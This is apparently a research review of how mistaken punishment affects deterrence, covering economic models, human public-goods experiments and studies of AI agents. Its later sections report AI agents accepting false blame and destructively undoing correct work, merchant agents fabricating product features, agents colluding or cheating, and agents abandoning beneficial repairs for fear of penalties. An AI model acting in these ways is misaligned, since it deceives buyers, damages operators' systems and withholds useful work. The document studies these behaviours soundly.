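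The platform could also raise both the sanction and the standard of evidence. Suppose it doubles the sanction from 15 to 30, and the higher standard reduces the share of harmful acts it punishes from 60% to 30% and the share of beneficial acts it punishes from 20% to 5%. The expected sanction for a harmful act is still 9, but the expected sanction for a beneficial act falls from 3 to 1.5. Kaplow argues that under monitoring, raising both is generally worthwhile until the sanction reaches its maximum. For AI agents, the largest sanction is often removal, so a platform that uses removal should require strong evidence. Ye and Steinhardt's Naive mechanism did the opposite by acting on a single unchecked report.

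Investigators look for a culprit only after someone has noticed harm, such as a missing backup. Honest agents are therefore at risk of mistaken punishment only when someone else has done damage, so deterring damage also protects them. Suppose a platform has 50 incidents a month and punishes an innocent agent in 10% of them, or 5 a month. It then starts accepting weaker evidence, which doubles the error rate to 20% but deters enough damage to cut incidents to 20 a month, so mistaken punishments fall to 4. Kaplow thinks it plausible that accepting weaker evidence would reduce mistaken punishments in this way where the standard of proof is already high.

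A random audit gives agents the same incentives as monitoring but has different costs, because every extra act, good or bad, adds to the number of audits. In this model, chilling a benign act can be desirable if the act is worth less than the expected cost of auditing it. That could matter for AI agents, which can produce many trivial actions with little effort. A project might reasonably discourage thousands of cosmetic code changes that all need review, but not a repair that stops a leak, because the repair is worth far more than its audit.

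### What an agent knows but cannot prove

Kaplow assumes that people know whether their own act is harmful. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, drop that assumption and study a decision-maker who must judge whether a risky project will succeed. The decision-maker has one piece of information that a court can check later, such as a doctor's test results, and another that it cannot, such as the doctor's trained impression of the patient.

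In the model, an unbiased agent gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while a biased agent gains 1 from going ahead either way. If the project fails, a court looks at the verifiable information and decides whether to punish the agent. Society would like both types to go ahead when at least one of two signals, one verifiable and one private, is good, and to hold back when both are bad. The difficult case is when the verifiable signal is bad and the private one is good. The unbiased agent should then go ahead, but if the project fails, the court will see only the bad signal, and the decision will look reckless. The agent therefore gives too much weight to what it can prove and neglects useful knowledge that it can't prove.

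A coding agent deciding whether to ship a risky fix faces a similar problem. The tests are the verifiable signal, and the agent's reading of the code is the private one. In one of the paper's examples, about 69% of projects are good and the private signal is right 75% of the time. With these numbers, the paper's formulas give the following limits on the punishment for a failure that the tests had warned about.

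| Accuracy of the tests | Smallest punishment that stops a biased agent when both signals are bad | Largest punishment that still lets an unbiased agent trust its good private signal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.69 |

When the test is 70% accurate, any punishment between 1.32 and 1.89 does what society wants, which is to stop the biased agent while still letting the unbiased agent act on what it knows. At 80%, no punishment does both, because stopping the biased agent takes at least 1.19, and anything above 0.69 makes the unbiased agent ignore what it knows. With a more accurate test, a bad test result makes failure and punishment more likely, which worries both types. But the unbiased agent also cares about the failure itself, so it gives up sooner.

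Better verifiable information can therefore make decisions worse overall. In this example, if 55% of agents are unbiased and the platform fixes the best punishment in advance, the average value of a decision drops from 0.51 to 0.47 when the tests reach 75% accuracy. It does not recover until they are slightly over 80% accurate, though nearly perfect tests would lead to better decisions than tests just below or just above 75%. Better private information, by contrast, always helps in the main version of the model, where the court tries to punish agents with bad motives. If the court instead punishes agents for acting against what they knew, better private information can also lower welfare.

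Kuvalekar and colleagues find that punishing agents for holding back doesn't work as a remedy in their main model. A biased agent is always at least as willing to go ahead as an unbiased one, so holding back is a sign of good motives, and a court that wants to punish only biased agents won't punish it. A platform that commits to its penalties in advance could still do so, but it would need a reliable way to tell when an agent should have acted.

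Making the private signal verifiable is more promising. If the platform could see both signals, it could punish only the agents that acted against both, and the conflict would disappear. This is often easier with AI agents than with doctors, because a platform can save the files and messages an agent read before it acted, but can't save a doctor's impression of a patient. In the backup example, a snapshot showing the keys in the public folder would support the repair much better than a more sensitive detector of suspicious deletions. An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, since a dishonest agent could write the same justification.

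### Whether AI agents fit the model

Kaplow and Kuvalekar and colleagues write about people and do not test their models on AI agents. In a laboratory test with people, an experimenter can pay them money and knows roughly what they stand to gain or lose. An AI agent's gain has to come from its instructions or its training. An agent sent to correct a date format gains nothing from fixing a backup job if it pursues only its assigned task. In the model, even a tiny added risk of a sanction would then stop it from making the repair. If its training has also made it inclined to protect users, it may accept a considerable risk, but nobody can tell from the prompt how strong that inclination is.

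The size of a sanction is just as uncertain, because an agent that is removed loses only what it would otherwise have achieved. Suppose a marketing agent in a fifteen-round contest expects to gain 2 per round. If it is removed at the end of round 3, it loses 24, which is enough to deter the beneficial act in the first example. By the end of round 12 it would lose only 6, which is too little to deter the harmful one. The same rule can therefore be too harsh early in an agent's work and too lenient near the end, if the agent knows when the work will end.

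The model also assumes that agents have some idea of the probabilities. An agent trained by trial and error doesn't need to estimate them, because training makes penalised acts rarer, as it did for the pricing agents of Chica and colleagues. An agent that only reads about penalties in its prompt does have to estimate them. Ye and Steinhardt's agents saw bans without the reasons for them, so they could not tell whether a ban had followed a harmful act or an unusual good one. In the first example, an agent that estimates its risk at 0.40 when the true figure is 0.20 will abandon the beneficial act at any sanction above 10.5, even though the platform's detector is working well.

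Finally, AI agents may react to a change in the rules all at once. Kaplow weighs the few extra harmful acts that a harsher sanction deters against the few extra good acts it chills, which makes sense if gains vary from person to person. But if 800 of the 1,000 agents on a platform run on the same model with similar instructions, they probably weigh a given repair similarly. Small increases in the sanction might then have no visible effect until one of them stops most of the 800 from making repairs. Randomness in the agents' outputs and differences in their histories would soften the change, but a platform that raises penalties slowly and watches for a gradual decline in useful acts could still miss the danger.

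## How do people behave when they can be punished by mistake?

Economic models predict that mistaken punishment gives people less reason to behave well. This is hard to test in real courts because it is nearly impossible in practice to separate correct convictions from wrongful ones (Rizzolli and Tremewan, 2018). In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the error rate and knows who was honest.

Most of the experiments use a public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared project. The contributions are multiplied and divided equally among the group. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each person earns more by keeping their own money and still getting a share of what the others put in. In many versions, players then see what the others contributed and can pay to fine them. When this information is accurate,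 fines usually raise contributions.

### Unpredictable penalties

In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021), 320 people from 41 countries played this game online in groups of four. Each player received 10 coins per round, and the project doubled whatever they contributed. A player could then spend coins to fine another. In the control condition, each coin spent cost the target 3 coins. In the other conditions, the target's loss was random. It still averaged 3 coins but ranged from 2 to 4, 1 to 5 or 0 to 6. Fines always reached the intended player, so the experiment tested fines of random size, not fines on the wrong person.

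Arbitrariness reduced average earnings from 10.1 coins per round in the control group to 5.6 in the group with the widest range. Players would have earned 10 each if nobody had contributed or punished, so even in the control group, punishment cost players nearly everything they had gained by cooperating.

Players contributed less and punished more. In the control group, 62% contributed at least 8 of their 10 coins, compared with 31% under the widest range, where many settled on about half. The chance that a player punished somebody in a given round rose from 35% to 53%. Much of the extra punishment fell on the wrong people, since spending on fines against players who had contributed more than the punisher rose from 0.42 to 0.93 coins.

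These fines against generous players seem to account for most of the drop in contributions. When Salahshour and colleagues controlled for who punished whom, the link between randomness and lower contributions was no longer significant. They suggest that players felt unfairly treated and lashed out, but the experiment did not measure players' feelings.

### Punishing on false evidence

In Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni's *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), the size of the fine was fixed and the evidence was unreliable. In the experiment, 192 people, mostly students in Bonn, played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 units to contribute or keep, and saw a figure for each other player's contribution. Depending on the condition, that figure was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise it was a random number. The players knew these rates.

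Even at 90% accuracy, honest people face a good deal of suspicion. Each of the three other players received a separate figure, so in every round there was a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of them saw a false figure. At 50% accuracy, the chance was 87.5%.

| Accuracy of the figures | Fines allowed | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 36.7 |
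| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 35.5* |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 35.5* |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 35.3* |

*Calculated from the game's payoff rules and the average contributions and fines. The row with accurate figures and no fines uses data from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, adjusted for a difference in starting money.*

At 90% accuracy, people contributed almost as much as they did with perfect information. But the extra fines cancelled the benefit, and they earned about the same as groups with no fines. At 50% accuracy, they earned clearly less than groups that could not punish. Without fines, people contributed nearly the same amount whether the figures were accurate or not, so bad information did little harm by itself.

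Grechenig and colleagues found that players fined one another at 12.8% of opportunities when information was perfect and at 25.2% when it was 50% accurate, although the researchers had expected people to hold back when they might be punishing someone innocent. At 50% accuracy the fines were slightly smaller, averaging 1.84 points instead of 2.20, and depended less on the figures, so the players apparently understood that the evidence was weak.

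When fined, people who had given less than the group average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 units for each point of punishment, while those who had given the average or more lowered theirs by about 0.5. These reactions were much the same however accurate the evidence was. More false evidence therefore did harm mainly because it led to more fines for cooperative people, rather than because each fine discouraged them more.

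In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) studied only mistakes that make honest people look guilty. They had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in groups of three, contributing either all or none of their 20 tokens each round. In half of the conditions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution, but a free rider never appeared as a contributor. Each token spent on regular punishment took 3 tokens from the target. Strong punishment took 6 and could push the target's earnings for the round below zero.

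| | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate records | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Contribution, 10% of contributions misrecorded | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Net earnings, accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Net earnings, 10% of contributions misrecorded | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

When records were accurate, people earned more under harsher punishment. When records could be wrong, people earned less under regular punishment than in any other condition, because they kept fining each other for all 50 rounds without ever reaching full cooperation. It is somewhat uncertain, however, that they earned less than they would have with no punishment. A regression found that regular punishment lowered earnings, but a simpler test that treated each group as one observation found no significant difference.

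Strong punishment raised contributions to 16 tokens despite the misrecording, but the fines cost so much that earnings were not significantly higher than without punishment. This partly supports the earlier economic argument for severe sanctions, since severity restored deterrence. But that argument combines a severe sanction with a higher standard of evidence, whereas these players could punish based on a record they knew could be false.

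People also reacted less to a mistake they could explain. When records were unreliable and punishment was regular, each point of punishment lowered a contributor's chance of contributing again by roughly 10 percentage points if their record had been correct, but by only about 2 percentage points if it had been wrong. A contributor with a false record could probably see why the others had fined them. Players in the Bonn experiment could not see why, because they never learned what figures the others had seen.

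### Is wrongful punishment worse than letting offenders go?

The standard economic model treats letting the guilty go and punishing the innocent as equally bad for deterrence. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this with a game in which players could steal €10 from a stranger, and the fine for stealing was also €10. With no mistakes, stealing gained nothing, but 29% of the 48 people in the first study still stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When the game fined every thief and also half of the honest players, 87% stole.

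In a second study, 144 people each played one version of the game and made a single decision, so that earlier choices could not influence it. Two versions also changed how much money the player started with.

| Starting money | Mistake | Honest player ends with | Thief ends with | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| €10 | Half of honest players fined | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
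| €0 | Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |
| €20 | Half of honest players fined | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |

Wrongful fines look more damaging than missed thefts in the first two rows, but less damaging in the other two. Whichever mistake the game made, more people stole when they stood to end up with nothing. Ordinary risk aversion would predict this, because €10 matters more to someone who might otherwise have €0 than to someone who is sure of €10. Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign of a separate reaction to the injustice of a wrongful fine. Each version had only 36 players, though, so the gap between 75.0% and 91.7% is six people.

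This game makes honesty unusually unattractive. A thief in the second row takes €10, pays €10 and always finishes with €10, while an honest player finishes with €10 at best. Nobody could lose money by stealing in any of the four versions, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when honesty carries some risk but misconduct carries more.

*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) compared the same two mistakes in a public goods game with 390 economics students in Copenhagen. Each player in a group of five had 20 points to keep or contribute, and each point contributed gave every member 0.3 points. Players were fined either 0.6 or 0.8 points for each point they kept. Software imposed the fines, so they didn't depend on anyone's anger or judgement.

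With a fine of 0.8 per point kept, contributing is the better choice, because a player gets 0.3 from contributing a point and only 0.2 from keeping it. If half of the free riders escape the fine, the expected fine on a kept point is only 0.4, so keeping it is worth 0.6. If half of all players instead pay the full fine whatever they do, keeping a point adds to the fine only in the other half of cases, so its expected cost is again 0.4. The two mistakes therefore weaken the incentive to contribute by the same amount.

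Without mistakes, the 0.8 fine raised average contributions to 86% of the maximum, from 24% with no fines. Mistakes at a rate of 25% or 50% cut contributions by 23% to 42%, depending on the condition. Wrongful fines and missed free riders reduced contributions by about the same amount in three of the four combinations of fine and error rate. In the fourth, with the larger fine and the higher error rate, contributions were 1.7 points lower under wrongful fines than under missed free riders.

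Mistakes also lowered contributions when the fine was only 0.6, which surprised Markussen and colleagues. A purely self-interested player should ignore a fine that small and contribute nothing, with or without mistakes. Many players contributed anyway, perhaps out of fairness or in the hope that others would too, and mistakes made them less willing to do so.

An earlier experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, which Markussen and colleagues describe, did find a difference. One participant acted as a monitor and decided whom to punish. Contributions eventually fell faster when the monitor's information could incriminate honest players than when it could clear guilty ones, because monitors punished less often when they might be punishing someone innocent. Contributors reacted in much the same way to either kind of mistake once it had happened.

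Together, the experiments do not show that wrongful punishment harms cooperation more than missed violations do. Sousa (2010), for example, found that sanctions failed to raise cooperation when they were rarely enforced. But wrongful punishment can do more harm overall even when the harm to cooperation is equal. In the Copenhagen game, for the same contributions and error rate, wrongful fines leave the average player worse off than missed fines do, by as much as 8 of their 20 points when half of the players are at risk and the fine is large. The expected loss is the same for a full contributor, who may be fined for nothing, as for a free rider, who loses the chance of escaping a fine.

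### Whether people mind the injustice

The Copenhagen students considered it less fair to fine a full contributor than to let a free rider go. Asked how they thought others in their session would judge each mistake, 58% chose "unfair" or "very unfair" for the wrongful fine and 45% for the missed free rider. But when Markussen and colleagues measured how much players would pay to replace wrongful fines with missed free riders, players offered about what they stood to save at the 25% error rate and less than that at the 50% rate. At 25%, they offered 3.8 and 4.6 points for changes worth 3 and 4 on average. At 50%, they offered 4.2 and 5.5 points for changes worth 6 and 8.

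People may react differently to injustice when they can leave the system. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could move between groups that arranged punishment differently. The number who chose a central authority depended on how well players could observe each other's contributions and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment. Honest people may therefore leave a system that often punishes them, which a game with fixed groups cannot show.

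### What carries over to AI agents

None of these experiments involved AI agents, but some of the behaviour in them does not depend on human feelings. In the Copenhagen game, the students decided how much to contribute under each type of mistake before they had experienced either. Reading the rules was enough to cut their contributions by at least 23%. The participants in the theft game also received no feedback between decisions. An AI agent could make the same calculation without fear, resentment or memory of past punishment, if it read the error rates in its instructions and the fines obstructed its goal.

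Reacting as cooperative people did in Bonn and Sydney requires memory, because a contributor has to know about last round's fine to give less this round. An agent that keeps a record of recent rounds could react this way. Agents without memory could not respond to a past fine, either by giving less, like the discouraged contributors, or by giving more, like the free riders who gave more after a fine.

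Findings about anger are harder to apply to AI agents. Players in Salahshour and colleagues' experiment punished others more after being punished themselves, and revenge is one plausible reason. A language model might behave similarly because it learned from human writing, or it might process a fine like any other number in its context. We cannot tell which from the human data. It is also unclear whether the findings about people who handed out fines apply to AI agents. The Bonn players punished more often as their evidence got worse, whereas a program that checks evidence can use a fixed threshold.

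The games also leave out much of what makes people cautious outside the laboratory. Participants risked a few coins or euros in anonymous sessions and could not lose a career or a reputation. Nobody was expelled, so we can learn little from these results about removal.

A more important difference is the alternative to the good act. In the experiments, a player who stopped contributing was doing what the fines were meant to prevent, and contributors were fined by mistake at random, not because contributing looked suspicious. An agent that finds access keys leaking from a backup job can leave the job alone and carry on with its assigned work, which breaks no rule and attracts no attention. The experiments are therefore good evidence that mistaken punishment weakens cooperation, but only indirect evidence that it discourages unusual good acts. They may even understate that danger, because an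 agent that wants to stay honest can avoid such an act without misconduct.

Human reactions also matter on a platform where every participant is an AI agent, because people decide where to deploy the agents. An operator can remember a wrongful ban that the agent has no record of, and can move the agent to another platform or instruct it to be more cautious.

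## How do AI agents respond to accusations and penalties?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether blame and punishment change how AI agents behave. Many agents give in to a false accusation and undo correct work. But agents often don't change their behavior when they face a penalty, even if their instructions mention it or they can see it in their own ratings.

### False accusations against correct work

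Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built a benchmark called CAVE-BENCH to test what an agent does when somebody wrongly blames its work for a failure. Each of the 365 tasks reaches a point where the work is correct. In about half, the agent has just done and checked the work itself, and in the rest it takes over finished work with a record of the reasons for it. The agent then reads, in a message or a project file, that the work caused some later problem, but not how to fix it.

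In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The project's history contains the ticket that approved the certificate, but the agent would need the provider's dashboard, which it can't open, to check the accusation. The site has no replacement certificate, so removing this one would cut off secure access. The sensible response is to keep the certificate and ask for the missing information. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged these facts and removed the certificate anyway, while three other models kept it.

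Mao and colleagues measure acceptance of blame, use of evidence and harm. A language model reads the record of each run and scores the first two as 0, 0.5 or 1. In an audit, its labels matched those of human experts 85% of the time for blame and 88% for evidence. A program measures harm by replaying a fixed set of events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting the share that fail.

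Together, the measures sort every run into one of six paths. For Claude Opus 5, the shares were:

| | Work intact | Work damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first cited the evidence for the work | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Agent did not fully use the evidence and accepted blame | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Agent did not fully use the evidence and did not accept blame | 2.8% | 3.9% |

Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code, a program that gives models tools for working on software. The share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% to 60.06%.

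| Model | Accepted blame at least partly | Damaged the work | Average share of events that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 18.4% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 50.6% |

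All these agents were innocent, so a platform that treated an admission as proof of guilt would wrongly convict more than two thirds of the Qwen agents. Similarly, in *From Apology to Action*, a 2026 paper on apologies between language-model agents, a Mistral model playing simple games often apologised after rounds in which it had cooperated and the other player had betrayed it.

When the stronger models damage work, they have often already found the evidence supporting it. Opus 5 had done so in 59% of its damaging runs, whereas 95% of Qwen's followed a confession. This difference seems to arise because Opus 5 finds the evidence far more often, not because it takes evidence less seriously. Opus 5 cited the evidence in 88% of its runs and damaged the work in about 13% of those. Qwen cited it in only 25% of its runs, and the published figures imply that it damaged the work in at most about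 13% of those as well.

Where the accusation appears also matters. When it was in the project's own context, such as a file of standing instructions, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Having just checked the work didn't help much. Across the 14 models, agents resisted with evidence about 7 percentage points less often when they had recently finished the work than when they had inherited it, although average harm was about one point lower.

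The agent that switched off the leaking backup job could easily end up in this position. If someone blames it for the missing backups in a project note, it may turn the job back on and expose the keys again. The project would then lose a useful repair even though nobody had punished the agent.

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each running in four different agent programs. Without a remedy, the models damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule lowered this to 13.2% by requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work. A gate lowered it to 11.9% by blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed them. The most effective remedy was a version of the gate that switched on only when the recent transcript seemed to show a false confession or a failure to use evidence. It lowered the damage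 rate to 10.8% and cut the average share of failed events from 34.4% to 8.9%.

These gains may be overstated, because every accusation in the benchmark is false. A gate that prevented all corrections would get a perfect score here, but it would do serious harm on a project where some accusations are true. Mao and colleagues leave true accusations to future work.

CAVE-BENCH tests accusations but not penalties, since the agent loses nothing by keeping the work. The accuser is often someone the agent would normally obey, such as a team lead, and the main experiment has no condition in which the same person asks for a fix without blaming anyone. Some of the damage may therefore come from the agent's general tendency to do what people ask rather than from the accusation.

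### Penalties that cost a merchant sales

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI agents act as merchants that write listings for products from real catalogues and compete for buyers. Each merchant sees only some of a product's true features and may add others. An added feature counts as a fabrication if it isn't in the product's full record. Under competitive pressure, merchants told to be honest still fabricated 63% to 80% of the features they added, depending on the model.

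The platform can't check the features, so it relies on complaints. Some misled buyers complain, but so do some satisfied buyers, by mistake. If *D* is the share of buyers who complain and *r* is the merchant's reputation between 0 and 1, the penalty to its reputation is

*P* = *c* (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

The platform chooses *c*, the overall severity. The allowance τ excludes from the penalty the complaints that an honest merchant would be expected to attract. In the main simulations, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain and τ is about 7.5%, so an honest merchant with an average round loses nothing. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty larger for trusted merchants, because buyers check their claims less closely and each complaint is likely to reflect more lies. At a complaint rate of 10%, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.115*c* and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses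 0.07*c*.

Yang and colleagues report that honest sellers are "fully unaffected". They measure this by the sales that a truthful merchant keeps.

| Penalty rule | Sales that a truthful merchant keeps |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Fixed severity, no allowance | 91% |
| Three established rules for tracking reputation or complaints | 96% each |
| The new rule without its allowance | 89% |
| The new rule | 100% |

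This is good evidence that an allowance for noise can protect honest sellers' income. It would probably protect small sellers less well, since their complaint rates vary more by chance. If a truthful seller has 100 buyers and each has a 5% chance of complaining, eight or more, enough to trigger a penalty, will complain in about 13% of rounds. With 1,000 buyers, the complaint rate would almost never get that high. An unlucky round also brings the most trusted sellers the harshest penalties, because severity rises with reputation.

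But the result concerns sales, not behaviour. The truthful merchant's fabrication level is fixed at zero in this calculation, so it could not have become more cautious. A chilling effect would mean that a merchant stops mentioning a true feature, such as that a jacket is waterproof, for fear of complaints. Yang and colleagues don't report how many true features merchants dropped, and readers can't infer it from their main measure, the share of added features that are false. That share could fall because merchants lie less or because they add more true features.

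The study's other main claim is that merchants fabricate less once lying reduces their sales. To test this, Yang and colleagues paired the penalty with a short note that appeared after a merchant's rating fell. The note, which did not mention honesty, instructed the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. Other merchants received a neutral note of the same length at the same moments as a placebo.

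| Penalty | Note | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Neutral | Almost none (between a rise of 0.04 and a fall of 0.02) |
| Yes | Neutral | Almost none beyond the neutral note alone |
| Yes | About reputation | Fell by 0.17 to 0.62 compared with the neutral note and no penalty |

*These are the results for the version in which the merchant kept the note for the rest of the run. Fabrication is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.*

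The penalty alone changed very little. The merchants could see their star ratings falling and were losing sales, but they kept making up features until a note prompted them to think about the cause. The two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, lied the most at first and improved the most. Merchants without a lasting memory of the note became honest while their ratings were falling, then started lying again once the ratings recovered.

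Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants become honest out of self-interest. The placebo rules out the possibility that any extra note would have the same effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of the note's wording from that of lost sales. When the researchers showed the reputation note in every round, merchants became honest even when lying carried no penalty, so the wording alone can evidently produce much of the effect. But explaining in the prompt how lies reduce sales was not enough. Merchants wrote about correcting themselves, yet roughly half of the features they added were still false, compared with 6% to 31% when they received the note after their ratings fell.

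An honest merchant could receive the same note after a burst of mistaken complaints. Because the note does not identify the behaviour at fault, the merchant might respond by removing its most unusual true claims. The effective version stays in memory, so one unlucky round could influence all the later ones. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and their allowance for noise makes it less likely, but the note could plausibly discourage true claims by an agent that would otherwise ignore the penalty.

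### Punishment in public goods games

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each per round, and could pay one token to take three from another player. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, this option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

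The agents did not appear to take revenge either. Across model sizes, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next ranged from −0.13 to 0.12, where 0 means no relationship. Agents at three of the six model sizes punished generous players more than selfish ones. At two of these sizes, they already did this in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so it could not have been revenge.

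However, the agents may not have known enough to respond. Teo's appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt exactly, and none of the prompts that ask for a contribution mention punishment. They list past contributions and earnings but not fines, and the prompt that asks whom to punish also omits the fines an agent has received. If these prompts are complete, an agent could not have given more to avoid a fine it didn't know about, and it could have noticed a past fine only through its earnings. The experiment would then show little about how agents react to punishment they know about. Teo also warns that the software recorded a punishment decision as zero whenever it could not read the agent's answer.

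*Avalon-M1*, a 2026 paper on training a model with rewards shared by a group, reports nearly the opposite result from a public goods game played at successive points in training. Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, then fell to 31% and only partly recovered. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Training on group rewards may have made these agents more responsive to punishment than Teo's, but the models and the game also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

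Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose each round between a group that allowed rewards and fines and a group that allowed neither. These agents saw recent sanctions, unlike the agents in Teo's printed prompts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about the same as people in the original experiment (18.3). But the people issued 1.66 fines for every reward, while Llama issued 0.06. Every model used rewards more than fines.

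Several models trained to reason at length before answering contributed much less. One of them, o1-mini, gave 5.4 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. Because agents chose their own group, it is hard to tell whether sanctions made them generous or generous agents preferred sanctions. The models are also old, as the experiments were run in early 2025. The results suggest that a fine that works by deterring people may have little effect among language models that rarely impose one.

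Being cooperative can attract punishment. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four language models send brief messages in a ten-round game with fines. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers raised the return on contributions from 1.6 to 4 times the amount given, communication led to full cooperation and slightly higher earnings.

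The same study shows that a written record of bad experiences can affect an agent in a new situation. Before the main game, some agents played shorter games in which betrayal usually paid. Another model then summarised the strategic lessons and added them to the agents' prompts. Those agents earned an average of 154 tokens in the main game, compared with 251 for agents that had played the same shorter games but received neutral advice. Madmoun and Lahlou found what they call learned pessimism, such as a belief that betrayal was inevitable, in 62% of the reasoning records they examined from agents given the strategic lessons, and in fewer than 5% of those from agents given neutral advice.

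An agent's notes about sanctions could do similar damage. Suppose a platform once removed an agent for a correct repair, and the operator wrote in a summary for later agents that repairs outside the assigned task lead to bans. An agent that reads this on a different platform with a better review process may leave a leak unrepaired to avoid a risk that no longer applies.

### Penalties that an agent only reads about

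The most direct evidence on whether models respond to the size of a stated penalty comes from question answering. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one, and get 0 for declining to answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty, 91% for 10 points and 99% for 100.

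The models hardly responded to the penalty. Even when it was 100, they answered almost every question, including many on a very difficult test where they were usually wrong. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence was useful, though, because scores on the difficult test improved for every model when Wang and colleagues applied the formula to it themselves. GPT-5 nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to nearly 0 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

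These penalties were for real mistakes, not for correct answers wrongly marked as errors. They also punished what models usually do, which is answer. With an unusual repair, the agent's habit is probably to ignore the leak and finish its assigned task. A model that keeps answering despite a penalty of 100 might still abandon a repair over a small penalty. Wang and colleagues' results show that a stated penalty often fails to overcome a habit, but not how large a penalty it takes to discourage something the agent rarely does anyway.

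Stated punishments mattered much more in *Law in Silico*, a 2025 study of a society simulated with language models. The crime rate rose sharply when the agents were told that people rarely got into trouble for an offence, and fell to zero in all three scenarios when they were told that serious consequences were likely. However, these agents were playing people, so the models may have been predicting how a person would react to prison rather than protecting their own ability to finish a task.

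Being watched has had weaker effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents their behaviour, reasoning or both would be monitored generally reduced collusion, but only marginally. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), when agents learned that a human auditor reviewed their chat, they posted about their own tasks twice as often, mostly to point out a test that contradicted their instructions. They also cheated slightly less, though that comparison was exploratory. The agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to, not as a threat. Oversight can therefore make agents more forthcoming, at least when nothing suggests that they might be punished for what they report.

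### The missing experiment

We found no experiment that varies the risk of a mistaken penalty and measures whether honest agents become more cautious. CAVE-BENCH has innocent agents but no penalties, Wang and colleagues penalise agents for real errors, and the truthful merchant in Yang and colleagues' study cannot change its behaviour. A suitable experiment could combine the useful parts of all three.

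The agent would have ten routine coding tasks, each worth 2 points. Before the first one, it would come across a problem such as the leaking backup job. Fixing the problem would be within the rules and worth 4 points, but a reviewer might mistake the fix for sabotage and remove the agent before it could earn the 20 points from the routine tasks. The instructions would state the probability of this mistake, which the researchers would set at 0%, 5%, 15%, 25% or 50%. They would keep the chance of punishment for real sabotage constant.

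An agent that only wants points should make the repair as long as the added risk is below 20%, since 4 / 20 = 0.2. If it stops at 5%, it is more cautious than its own interests require, and if it continues at 50%, it is ignoring the risk, as Wang and colleagues' models did. A second version would give no points for the repair, so any repairs the agent still made would indicate how much risk it accepts to benefit other people.

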